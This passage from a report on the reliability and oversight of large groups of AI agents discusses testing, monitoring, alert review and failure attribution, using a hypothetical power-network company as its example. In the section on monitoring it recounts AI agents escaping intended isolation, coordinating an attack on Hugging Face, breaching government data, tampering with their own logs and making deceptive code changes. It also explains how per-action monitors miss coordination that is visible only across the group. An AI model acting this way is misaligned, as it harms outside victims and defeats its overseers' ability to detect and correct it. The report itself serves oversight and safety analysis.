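The difficulty is getting the proportions right. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this very demanding even when the target is only one failure in 1,000. The test environment has to match the real one, the sample has to represent real use, the oracle has to be correct, and the future has to resemble the past. The company could sample from last year's crew messages, but those went to human clerks. Crew leaders may write more briefly once they know an agent reads their messages, or more carefully after an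 agent misunderstands them. Either change would make last year's sample less representative.

Simulation greatly increases the number of tests. Butler and Finelli accept that it can work for a system that acts rarely in service but quickly in a test. If the system in their example made one decision a month, and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall from over a million years to 16 days. They excluded such systems because a flight computer makes at least ten decisions a second, but the network company's agents are much slower. The company restores current about 300 times a day, or 12.5 times an hour. To claim less than one unsafe command in a billion hours, it would need

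3 × 1,000,000,000 × 12.5 = 37.5 billion

simulated decisions without a failure. At one cent each, these would cost $375 million.

A guard makes the task much easier. If it lets through one unsafe request in 10,000, independently of why the agent made it, the target for the agents can be 10,000 times less strict. The company then needs 3.75 million clean decisions, which cost $37,500. This is the best case for testing agents before use, because a feasible number of tests supports a strong claim about the whole system. But most of the claim's strength comes from the guard, and the claim fails if the guard and the agent rely on the same false record.

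Tests that use simulated decisions are also only as reliable as the simulation. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy used the same model for the agent and the customer. If the network company did this, the simulated crew leader and the records agent might share an understanding of "finished" that real crew leaders don't have. Running more simulations wouldn't reveal the difference. The company should include real messages in its tests and have crew leaders write new ones, especially about jobs that are only partly done.

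Rare-event methods direct more of the tests to dangerous situations. Suppose one crew message in 1,000 is ambiguous, and the records agent wrongly closes the job after one in 100 of those. Testers would need about 300,000 ordinary messages to see three mistakes, but only 300 ambiguous ones. They can then calculate the overall rate:

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000.

This saves much testing, but the estimate depends on knowing how often ambiguous messages occur. If they make up one message in 100 during a storm, the rate of resulting mistakes is ten times higher then. The method also does not measure mistakes that follow messages the testers thought were clear.

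Another method divides a long chain of events into steps. Engineers simulate ordinary work until a false entry appears, save the state of the system, and start many new runs from that point. If a line is wrongly released in some of these runs, the engineers save those states and continue from them. They can estimate the probability of a live line by multiplying the probabilities of the steps, without waiting for the whole chain to occur by chance. This suits groups of agents because each new run starts with the memories and messages that led to the error. But the engineers need to start from many different false entries, or all the later runs will share the peculiarities of a few.

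Testers can also insert errors themselves, which engineers call fault injection. Kahani and Bagherzadeh made the airline's tools return errors and malformed data. The agents passed every test, meaning they kept running and didn't show customers the raw error. But after receiving malformed data, an agent sometimes gave a plausible answer based on it. The program counted this as a pass because it didn't check whether the answer was true, so this test also needed a better oracle.

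Fault injection measures how well the group of agents contains an error but not how often errors occur. If the testers insert 3,000 varied false entries and none leads to an unsafe command, they can claim that fewer than one in 1,000 such entries would lead to one. They still have to estimate how many false entries the agents make in service and argue that the inserted entries resemble the real ones.

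All these methods work better on simpler systems, which is an argument for running fewer agents. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers can analyse reliability accurately only if few components interact and the interactions can be modelled simply. If the company keeps its agents in separate groups of 50 to contain errors, each group has only 19,600 combinations of three agents. Testers can study one group thoroughly, but they still have to check that the groups are alike and separate.

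### A result that could settle the dispute

The company could settle much of the disagreement by predicting how its agents will behave in service and then checking. Suppose tests of the assembled group find one false record in every 1,000 actions. At 200,000 actions a day, the company should expect 200 false records. If errors are independent and the estimate is accurate, the count should fall between about 172 and 228 on 95% of days. Before the agents started work, the company would have to publish a wider range that allowed for correlated errors and uncertainty in its tests. People would then check a random sample of records with the crews, without relying on what other agents had written.

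One success could be luck, so researchers would need to repeat this with different organisations, kinds of work and group sizes. If 20 organisations each gave a 95% range and about 19 of the results fell inside, tests before use would be much more trustworthy evidence about whole groups. The ranges would have to be narrow enough to be useful, because a range of zero to a million errors would contain almost any result. If many results fell outside the ranges even though the organisations had stayed within their envelopes, supporters of operational evidence would be right that the tests show little beyond the sampled conditions.

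The predictions might also hold for two months and then fail as the agents' memories grew. That would support giving safety claims an expiry date, and companies would have a better basis for choosing the date than guessing, as they have to now.

Neither Kahani and Bagherzadeh nor Kaliyev and Maryanskyy studied their systems in service, so their results can't answer the question. Even a long series of accurate predictions about false records wouldn't answer it for deaths, which should be far too rare to count this way. For deaths, the company would still have to show that an agent's false record can't defeat the crew's other protections.

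## Whether monitoring and human review can keep up

Monitoring the agents at work could still let the network company catch problems its tests missed. Supporters of operational evidence rely on this monitoring, as does any safety case in which a person stops an agent that has gone wrong. The company would have to record what the agents do, detect harmful actions in the records, and intervene before anyone gets hurt. It could do one of these well and still fail at the others, because recording mostly takes storage, detection takes computing and good judgement, and intervention takes people or devices that can act in time.

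### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. It meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days.

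OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem. Its own timeline starts with a note that one agent left for others in May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports an alert in June. The later dates in the table come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
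| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board |
| 27 June | An alert reaches on-call staff, who decide that the evaluation can continue |
| 8 July | Agents start the main message board |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack and blocks the evaluation |
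| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |
| 29 July | OpenAI reports shutting down one more version from the same family |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to connect it with its own agents. By then most of the activity had been over for a week, and the victim had already found the intrusion. People at OpenAI already had some of the relevant information, so more recording would not have solved the problem. The company acknowledges that leaders who handled a related incident on 5 July did not know about the board that colleagues had seen in May.

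The models were unusually good at hacking, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, so the incident can't show how often a network company's agents would do anything similar. It is better evidence about the capacity to monitor agents, because a well-funded AI company with expert staff was slow to understand what a group about the size of the network company's was doing.

### What to record

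OpenAI failed to preserve about 10% of the logs of the agents' activity, according to a September 2026 article in Fortune. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their data included a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board. The transcripts also lacked timestamps for individual actions, which OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct within the available time and computing budget. Timestamps can be essential to an investigation. The two bookings that left the hospital on its generators were only seconds apart, so an investigator without exact times couldn't tell which planner had checked an outdated schedule.

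Recording everything agents do can be expensive. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) use the example of a bank whose agents take on new clients. They argue that keeping and processing every reasoning step, tool use and exchange between agents would be impractical, and that several companies may hold parts of the data.

The network company has an easier task if it records only actions. Suppose each of its 200,000 daily actions takes 100 kilobytes, including the agent's identity, the time, the command and the sources it used. A year of records then takes

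200,000 × 100 kilobytes × 365 = 7.3 terabytes,

which fits on a single large disk. The total would grow quickly if the company also stored everything the agents read.

Network operators often reduce such costs by sampling. Srikumar and Nguyen mention logging one data packet in 1,000, which is enough to reveal a flood of traffic. Sampling would work poorly for the agents' actions, because at that rate the log would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of including the false entry for line 14. The company should keep every command and every change to a shared record, and sample only the long reasoning texts that surround them.

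### The cost of reading the records

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, averaging about three-quarters of an English word). Even if each transcript were only one million tokens long, a person reading 240 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them all. The researchers therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. They used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript.

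OpenAI's own review was much bigger. By early August it had used 3 million hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs) and scanned over 7 billion logs, at a cost that experts consulted by Fortune (2026) put between $4 million and $15 million. The review later expanded to other incidents. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day on it by October, using about 7,000 GPUs to examine around 50 petabytes of data. That works out at

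$500,000 / (7,000 × 24) ≈ $3

per GPU-hour. The earlier estimate implies between about $1.30 and $5, so the daily figure probably covers computing and little of the staff's time. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* states that one person would need 66 million years to read the data.

The review found serious incidents that nobody had noticed at the time. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's health insurance system. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the government on 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). An OpenAI executive agreed at the inquiry that the breach might never have been discovered if the company hadn't emailed the agency responsible.

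These costs are a poor guide to what the network company would pay, because its 7.3 terabytes are about 1/6,800 of OpenAI's 50 petabytes. Even if OpenAI spent $500,000 a day for 100 days, the same cost per byte would come to about $7,300 for a year of the network company's records. The company can probably afford to have software read everything its agents do, but deciding what to do with the results is harder.

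### Two thousand alerts a day

Suppose the company monitors its agents with the AI judge from the testing example, which catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Each day the judge raises about 2,000 false alerts and 1.8 real ones. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes 167 hours, or about 21 people working eight hours without a break. Only about one alert in 1,100 is real, so a reviewer who checks 96 alerts a day sees a real one about every 12 working days.

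The company could instead review a random 1% of all actions. This takes the same 167 hours, but each harmful action has only a 1% chance of being sampled, so reviewers find one about every 50 days. Random review is still useful for measuring common errors, such as false records, but it is too slow for measuring what the monitor misses. The monitor misses one harmful action every five days, so a 1% sample of the actions it didn't flag would include one about every 500 days.

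Control-room engineers have long had to limit the number of alarms. EEMUA 191, a widely used British guide to alarm systems, rates an average of one alarm every ten minutes per operator as very likely to be acceptable and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. The monitor would produce 1.4 alerts a minute. To keep each person to one every ten minutes, the company would need 14 people on duty around the clock, or 42 eight-hour shifts a day. That is twice the earlier number because reviewers would spend only half their time on alerts.

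Averages also hide the worst periods. Before the 1994 explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms in about 11 minutes. The British safety regulator found that too many alarms, poorly prioritised, had contributed to the accident.

Even a reviewer with enough time may miss real alerts because they are so rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. Reading an agent's records is a different task, and the network company's real alerts would be ten times rarer. If its reviewers also missed 30% of real alerts, the monitor and reviewers together would catch 63% of harmful actions (0.9 × 0.7), compared with the 90% that the monitor flags.

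All this depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. Anthropic's monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. A monitor that flagged actions at that rate would give the network company about four alerts a day, which two people could review carefully. But a company can reduce alerts by making its monitor less sensitive, so a low number of alerts is reassuring only if the company also knows how many harmful actions the monitor misses.

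### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers estimate how many machines one person can supervise from two quantities. NT, the neglect time, is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. IT, the interaction time, is how long each intervention takes. After helping one machine, a supervisor can help others until the first needs attention again, so the estimate is

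NT/IT + 1.

If an agent can be left alone for 30 minutes and each intervention takes five, one person can supervise 30/5 + 1 = 7 agents. The network company would need 143 people on duty at once to supervise its 1,000 agents. For one person to supervise all of them, each agent would have to work safely alone for 999 × 5 minutes, or about three and a half days.

The estimate is best treated as an upper limit because it assumes that requests for attention never overlap and that a supervisor understands each situation immediately. For *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) had people supervise teams of two to eight simulated robots on a search-and-rescue task. They argued that a useful prediction must also consider how well people divide their attention, because a supervisor may help one robot while another needs help more.

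Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added waiting times to such a model for simulated drones. A drone might wait because the supervisor was busy with another, needed time to refocus, or hadn't realised that it needed help. Including these delays reduced the predicted number of drones each supervisor could handle by up to 67%, mainly because supervisors didn't notice when a drone needed help. If the network company's supervisors needed five extra minutes to work out what an agent had been doing, each could supervise 30/10 + 1 = 4 agents, and the company would need 250 supervisors on duty.

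Language-model agents may be harder to supervise than these machines in one respect. A drone's position is easy to show on a map, but a supervisor may have to read several agents' messages to find out why a job is marked "complete". Richard and colleagues warn that delegation between agents and changes in their behaviour can make an operator's understanding inaccurate, so a company can't assume its oversight is effective just because an operator is present.

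OpenAI (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 its agents did 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday in its research organisation. Before June, the agents did less work than the people. The change shows how quickly the amount of work to supervise can grow, though the ratio doesn't measure how many agents a person can supervise safely. The network company's 1,000 agents, running day and night, would do 3,000 eight-hour workdays of effort every day. To match OpenAI's ratio, the company would need nearly 1,000 people at work each day, most of whom would presumably have other work besides supervising agents.

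### When many agents need help at once

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, had this problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out many of the city's traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, which is a sensible precaution for any one car. Waymo says its cars got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but that requests arrived so fast that a backlog built up. Some cars waited for answers in the road and added to the congestion.

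Waymo's cars don't run on language-model agents, but the network company could have the same problem in a storm. Suppose its agents normally ask for help 60 times an hour. Seven people who take five minutes per request can answer 84 an hour, which leaves a comfortable margin. A storm raises the number to 240 an hour for two hours, so 480 requests arrive and the team answers 168. The backlog is then

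480 − 168 = 312 requests.

Review times on an average day don't show how long delays can last after a surge in requests. A request that arrives as the surge ends waits almost four hours. Once requests return to their normal rate, the team can clear only 24 old ones an hour, so the backlog lasts another 13 hours.

A company could keep extra staff on call, rank requests by urgency, or let agents handle some situations without asking. Waymo chose a version of the last option and said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. This shortens the queue of requests, but agents that act without approval need to be right more often.

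### Approval by habit

The company can focus human review on its most dangerous actions. It restores current about 300 times a day, and reviewing each request for five minutes takes 25 hours, or just over three full shifts, compared with 167 hours for the monitor's alerts. Srikumar and Nguyen also recommend matching monitoring to the risk, since an agent that summarises meetings needs less attention than one that checks loan applications.

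But the reviewers would almost never see an unsafe request. In the earlier example, 7.3 of the company's 730 harmful actions a year were unsafe switching requests. Reviewers would see 109,500 requests a year, so about one in 15,000 would be unsafe. A reviewer who has found the last 5,000 requests correct will be tempted to approve the next one without much thought.

Psychologists call a person's tendency to rely too much on a machine *automation bias*. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found the problem in experts as well as novices, and reported that simple practice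 didn't remove it. Professionals may still do better than students.

A reviewer of the switching request for line 14 would see "complete" in the record and "confirmed" in the schedule, just as the switching agent did. The company could make the review more useful by requiring a phone call to the crew leader, which gives the reviewer information that didn't come from an agent. Airport security software inserts images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners examine, and the company could similarly add ten fake unsafe switching requests a day, set up so that they could never reach a breaker. About one request in 31 would then be unsafe, which would keep reviewers more alert and show the company how often they miss unsafe requests.

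### AI monitors and tiered review

Using AI to check every action can take little extra computing. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic reduced the extra computing for one set of safety classifiers from 23% to about 1%. Anthropic ran a lightweight check on all traffic and a more computationally intensive one only on the small share that looked risky. Those classifiers look for policy violations in a model's outputs, so this result doesn't show how well such a system detects a false maintenance record.

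A second tier of monitoring can also reduce human work. Suppose a second AI monitor checks the 2,000 alerts and passes on 90% of the real ones and 2% of the false ones. People then have about 40 false alerts and 1.6 real ones to review.

| Arrangement | Alerts or actions for people each day | Review time | Harmful actions among them each day | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1% of actions | 2,000 | 167 hours | 0.02 | 1 in 100,000 |
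| One monitor | about 2,000 | 167 hours | 1.8 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Two monitors in sequence | about 42 | 3.5 hours | 1.6 | 1 in 26 |

This would reduce an impossible job to half a day's work for one person. The catch rate would fall from 90% to 81%, because the second monitor dismisses some real alerts and never checks the actions that the first one missed. The first monitor therefore has to be very sensitive, even if it raises many false alarms.

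The calculation also assumes that the second monitor can recognise the first one's mistakes. If the same wording misleads both, the second may keep half of the false alerts instead of 2%, which would leave people with 1,000 a day. It is more dangerous for a monitor to make the same mistakes as the agents it watches. If an agent misreads "6 finished, heading to 7" as the end of the job and reports "complete", a monitor that misreads the message the same way will find nothing wrong with the report.

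Wijk and colleagues found something like this in their own investigation. They analysed the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The model often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it described a deceptive code change without making the deception clear. A second AI reviewer suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the concern, partly because other agents had approved the change. The analysis agents also made more ordinary errors. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets.

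The researchers think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But they say people couldn't have done the work in the time available, since the agents' reports alone ran to more than 1,000 pages. Without AI help, the researchers would have understood far less of the incident. The network company will probably make the same compromise and rely on AI despite such errors. It can reduce the risk by using a different model for monitoring and, more importantly, by giving the monitor separate information, such as the crew's permit status.

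OpenAI offers more encouraging evidence. After the incident, it ran its automatic reviewer on a set of the runs involved and found that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, which suggests that detection was technically possible. However, OpenAI chose those runs because it knew something had gone wrong in them, and it doesn't report how many harmless actions the reviewer would flag in ordinary work. The result also doesn't show how staff would have responded to the alerts, and in June they had let the evaluation continue after an alert.

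### Patterns across the group

Many monitors examine one action at a time. According to The Indian Express, METR found that one such monitor could miss an action that fell outside its criteria or never reached it, and that a person could wrongly clear an action it had flagged. Chetan Arora of Monash University told the newspaper that monitors are also likely to miss slow, persistent attempts and coordination visible only at the group level. He said none of the 700 agents in the July attack looked suspicious individually. That seems too strong, since OpenAI's reviewer would have flagged many single actions, but the scale of the cooperation was visible only to someone who looked at the agents together.

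The network company could count events across all 1,000 of its agents. For example, it could count the agents that are refused access to something and then try another route, which Arora thinks monitors should treat as a warning sign. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of doing this on an ordinary day. The company would then expect ten such agents a day, and usually between 4 and 17 if they act independently. If 40 agents do it on one day, something has probably affected them all, even if each did it only once. A monitor that examined each agent separately might raise no alarm, or might raise 40 without connecting them.

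Group-level checks can also detect conflicting plans, such as the two outages on lines 14 and 15, but only if someone has described that kind of conflict. General statistical checks can detect a wider range of problems, but what they flag more often has an innocent explanation. For example, 40 agents might lose access to the same database in a storm and sensibly try a backup. The company therefore needs separate baselines for storms, as it does for detecting drift.

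Agents may also try to avoid detection, so a catch rate measured on honest mistakes may be too optimistic.

Human reviewers also need to see how the agents behave as a group. If separate teams had reviewed OpenAI's observation in May, its alert in June and its incident in July, each might have made a reasonable decision without knowing about the other two. The network company could have one person compare alerts from different departments each day and give that person the authority to stop the agents during an investigation.

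### Stopping the agents in time

Detection helps only if it comes before the harm. Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone noticed. That is much faster than the roughly two months OpenAI took to learn of the Medicare case, but the network company's agents take almost 17,000 actions in two hours.

The time people have to intervene varies greatly. On line 14, they had 50 minutes between the false entry and the line's release, enough for a phone call. They had no time once the switching agent sent its command. They might have months to catch a gradual change in the meaning of "complete". Monitoring with human review therefore suits false records and drift much better than commands to a breaker, which need a guard or a mandatory delay.

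An automatic hold can give reviewers more time. If the company holds every flagged action until someone reviews it, each agent will have about two actions a day held unnecessarily. That is tolerable if reviewers respond within ten minutes, but the 13-hour backlog after a storm would leave homes without power. Reid and colleagues warn that oversight of multi-agent systems can become overloaded faster than people can intervene, and holding every flagged action could itself cause that overload.

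OpenAI says it has improved its response since July. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company now monitors models in real time during tests and raises an alarm if one uses the internet in an unintended way. An executive told the inquiry that this had let OpenAI notify the New South Wales government of another hack within 48 hours. The News International dates a breach of a New South Wales government website to June. If this was the same incident, the 48 hours must have started when the breach was discovered, about three months after it happened.

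Srikumar and Nguyen argue that companies should monitor agents rather than simply restrict what they can do, because restrictions require a company to predict failures, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. This is a good reason to have both, but monitoring doesn't protect people from an unpredicted failure that takes effect in a second.

### Measurements that would settle the question

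The most useful number would be the share of harmful actions that the company stops before they do harm. To count as stopped, an action must appear in the records, the monitor must flag it, a reviewer must recognise it as harmful, and someone must stop it in time. Suppose these steps succeed 95%, 90%, 70% and 80% of the time, each figure being for actions that passed the step before. The overall share is then

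0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.80 ≈ 0.48.

Each step looks reasonably effective on its own, but about one of the two harmful actions each day still gets through. Companies usually publish at most one of these figures. Anthropic said it reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breaches of Australian government websites, which is reassuring only to the extent that its review would have detected such a breach.

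The company could measure the whole chain with unannounced drills. Testers would insert harmful actions into the agents' ordinary work, block their real effects, and record whether anyone stopped each one before it would have caused harm. As with the AI judge, the company would need 300 varied, independent cases without a miss to claim that its staff miss fewer than one in 100. It should also report the false alarms and reviewers' hours from these drills, because a team that has to halt half the agents to catch every harmful action hasn't kept up.

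Testers should run the drills with 100, 300 and 1,000 agents, keeping the number of agents per reviewer the same, and should run some during storms. They should also count how often monitors built on the agents' own model miss the agents' mistakes, and compare this with monitors that use another model or separate information. If the share of actions stopped in time stayed high in all these conditions, supporters of operational evidence would have a strong case for work where harm develops slowly. If that share fell as the group grew, even with more reviewers, the company would have good reason to run fewer agents or connect them less closely.

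## Who can be held responsible when agents fail together

Some harmful actions will get past the network company's tests, guards and monitors, and people will then ask who is responsible. They may mean three things. An engineer wants to know which step caused the harm so that the company can fix it. A manager may want to know who authorised the agents to take that step. An injured crew member wants to know who must explain what happened, prevent a repeat and pay compensation.

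Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. An investigation might find that the records agent caused the accident on line 14 by entering "complete". That wouldn't show who gave the agent permission to close jobs, or who should pay damages, since a program can't. The company might also owe the crew compensation even if nobody finds the exact step that caused the accident.

### Failures without a single cause

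*Failure attribution* means finding which agent and which step caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the cause as the earliest decisive error. A mistaken step in a failed run is a decisive error if correcting it, and letting the later steps adjust, would have made the run succeed.

This works less well for the two bookings that left the hospital on its generators. The hospital would have kept a power line if either the repair agent or the tree-cutting agent had chosen another day. If the repair booking came a few seconds earlier, choosing the earliest step would select it. That is a reasonable way to label data, but a few seconds' difference is a poor reason to blame the repair agent.

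Sometimes no single change would have prevented the accident. Suppose two agents separately and wrongly tell the switching agent that line 14 is clear, and either message is enough for it to restore the current. If only one message is corrected, the switching agent still restores the current. A test that changes one step at a time would therefore find neither agent responsible, although both were wrong.

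Other failures happen because nobody took a necessary step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) replayed 596 failed customer-service tasks to look for a step that made success impossible, and confirmed one in only 66 cases (11%). In most of the others, the agent stopped while it could still have succeeded. The share of failures with a confirmed step ranged from about 2% on retail tasks to nearly 40% on airline tasks.

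Experts disagree about causes too. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experienced annotators examined 289 failed runs and marked every step that helped cause the failure. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that any of them had marked, and 56.1% were marked by just one person. Annotators may differ because they expect different strategies. For example, one may think the agents should have searched the web first, while another would accept their decision to start by writing code. The annotators could mark as many steps as they liked, so they might have agreed more often if asked for one main cause.

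Failure attribution chooses among the agents' recorded steps, so it also leaves out decisions that people made before the run. On line 14, it could identify the false entry, but not the decisions to give each job a single status field and to let both of the switching agent's checks depend on the same record. Changing those decisions would probably prevent more accidents than correcting the records agent.

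### How well software finds the agent and the step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When from 184 failures in 127 multi-agent systems. The agents had been answering questions that required work such as browsing websites and reading files. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

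The researchers then had language models look for the same causes in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time until they found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the mistake. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, reading the whole log was best for naming the agent, with 53.5% correct, and reading step by step was best for naming the step, with 14.2% correct. Random guesses would have averaged about 21% and 12%, so the step result was only slightly better than chance. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

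Results were much better by 2026. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) had a model turn each log into a graph of what agents received, produced and passed on. A model then followed the graph back from the failure and checked each link against the log. On the shorter runs in Who&When, this method found the right step 55.2% of the time with Anthropic's Opus 5. Working from the raw log, Opus 5 found it 46.4% of the time, compared with 13.5% for GPT-4o in 2025, so much of the improvement probably came from better models.

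In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) started from the final result and used handoff records to select which steps to examine. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, their method found the right step in 46.2% of all Who&When runs. They gave the model the correct answers to the agents' tasks, but Bakish and colleagues didn't, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

Finding the decisive step in a long failed run remains difficult. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed runs in *LongRCA Bench*, where the decisive step came a median of 48 steps before the end. Their own method found that step in 24.1% of the runs.

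| Study | Runs | Right agent or role | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues | All of Who&When, averaged with and without the correct answer | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Shorter runs in Who&When | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Longer runs in Who&When | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Luo and colleagues | All of Who&When, with the correct answer | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Zhang, Feng and colleagues | Long runs | 51.1% | 24.1% |

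The two figures in the top row come from different methods, the better one for each task.

If software identified the right agent for 70% of the network company's 730 harmful actions a year, it would identify the wrong one for the other 219. That is too many mistakes to rely on it when deciding who should pay or face discipline, but it may still help the company decide what to fix. Zhang, Yin and colleagues found that all three of their methods correctly identified which agent made decisive errors most often across one system's failures, even though the methods were often wrong about individual runs.

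High scores for attributing failures can be misleading. In the data that Naagarajan and Streif examined, a rule that always named the last step, without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time. When an agent had given up, the convention was to place the label at or near the end, so the rule was mostly matching that convention. A larger dataset, Who&When Pro, avoids uncertain labels. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's creators inserted errors into successful runs and kept the runs that then failed, which gave them 12,326 failures with known causes. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the dataset's single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated". An accident with several contributing causes may be much harder to attribute than a run with one inserted error.

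In and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that models scored badly on earlier tests partly because those tests accepted only one answer. When they compared the models' rankings of likely causes with the judgements of all three annotators, the models did much better than chance, and combinations of models from different companies did best. Such software could give an investigator a useful list of possible causes.

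The investigator would then have to test them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that nobody can tell from a finished transcript whether an event caused a failure or merely occurred before it. For line 14, engineers would restore the system to its state just before the release, change "complete" to "open", and run the agents again.

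Restoring the state exactly is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test system in which tools failed at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed rarely and in 20 when they failed more often. The snapshot had left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers. When the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. The differences never changed the final outcome in this experiment, but they show that replays can match one another and still differ from the original run.

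### Identities and chains of delegation

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a complete log preserves evidence but doesn't establish why a run failed. Still, an investigation can hardly begin without one. The network company needs a separate identity for each running agent and a link from that identity to an *accountable owner*, the named person or body that must answer for the agent's actions. It also needs to log the whole chain of work and check authority again whenever one agent delegates to another.

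Shared credentials prevent a company from tracing an action to a particular agent. If 50 scheduling agents use one account called "scheduler", the log shows that "scheduler" released line 14, but not which agent did it. Each agent may also have had different information in its memory. The company can't suspend the faulty agent's account without stopping the other 49. Each copy therefore needs its own identity and a record of its model, instructions and memory at the time of each action.

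The chain also breaks when an agent gets a better-authorised one to act for it, which is known as the confused deputy problem. If the tree-cutting agent gets the switching agent to restore line 14, the switching agent sends the command under its own name. The breaker's log then shows a command from an agent that was authorised to send it, but doesn't show the tree-cutting agent or the person who gave that agent its task.

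To keep the chain intact, the request should carry the identity of everyone who passed it on, and the guard should check whether the original requester was allowed to have the line restored. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020, lets a digital pass list the earlier parties to a delegation, but systems must not use those names to decide on access. A company that adopted the standard without further checks could trace an improper request afterwards but might not stop it.

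The agents must not be able to edit the log. The Indian Express quotes Chetan Arora as saying that roughly one in five agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to tamper with their own activity records. The network company can have a separate program write each record to storage that agents can't change.

The network company has less control over a contractor's agents. Arora points out that when agents from different companies interact, there may be no single company that can see the whole chain. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the tools that are still missing. Until such standards exist, the network company can use its contracts to require that each outside agent has an identity and an owner, and that contractors share the relevant logs after an accident.

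### Records for investigating line 14

Suppose that line 14 became live while the crew was at tower 7, and that the crew's other protections also failed. Investigators would need at least six records:

| Record | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Crew message | The exact words "6 finished, heading to 7", the sender and the time |
| Maintenance entry | Which copy of the records agent wrote "complete", and from which message |
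| Release of the line | Which entries the scheduling agent read, and why it wrote "confirmed" |
| Switching command | The original request, everyone who passed it on, and the permission used |
| Equipment log | The position of the breaker, the state of the key and any override |
| Approval file | Who approved the agents' permissions and the "double check", who owned each agent that day, and what evidence they had |

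Investigators would start with the breaker and work backwards. The equipment log might show that the key was still in its box, so the circuit allowed the breaker to close. They would trace the switching command to the schedule, then to the maintenance entry, and finally to the crew leader's message. They could then replay the run with the false "complete" entry changed to "open" to test whether the breaker would still have closed.

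The approval file might show that a manager had accepted the schedule and the maintenance record as two independent checks, although one was copied from the other. Richard and colleagues note that the authority that decides to put a system into service is typically outside the organisation that tests it. The file therefore has to name the person who approved the agents for use, since the engineers who signed the test report may have had no say in that decision.

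Missing records add up. If each of the network company's six records had a 10% chance of being lost, about the share of logs that OpenAI lost from the July attack, and the losses were independent, investigators would have all six only

0.9^6 ≈ 53%

of the time. The losses would probably be connected in practice, for example because a storm disabled a server. The company should therefore keep copies in more than one place and regularly check that an investigator can reconstruct an ordinary job from start to finish.

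### Many hands and misplaced blame

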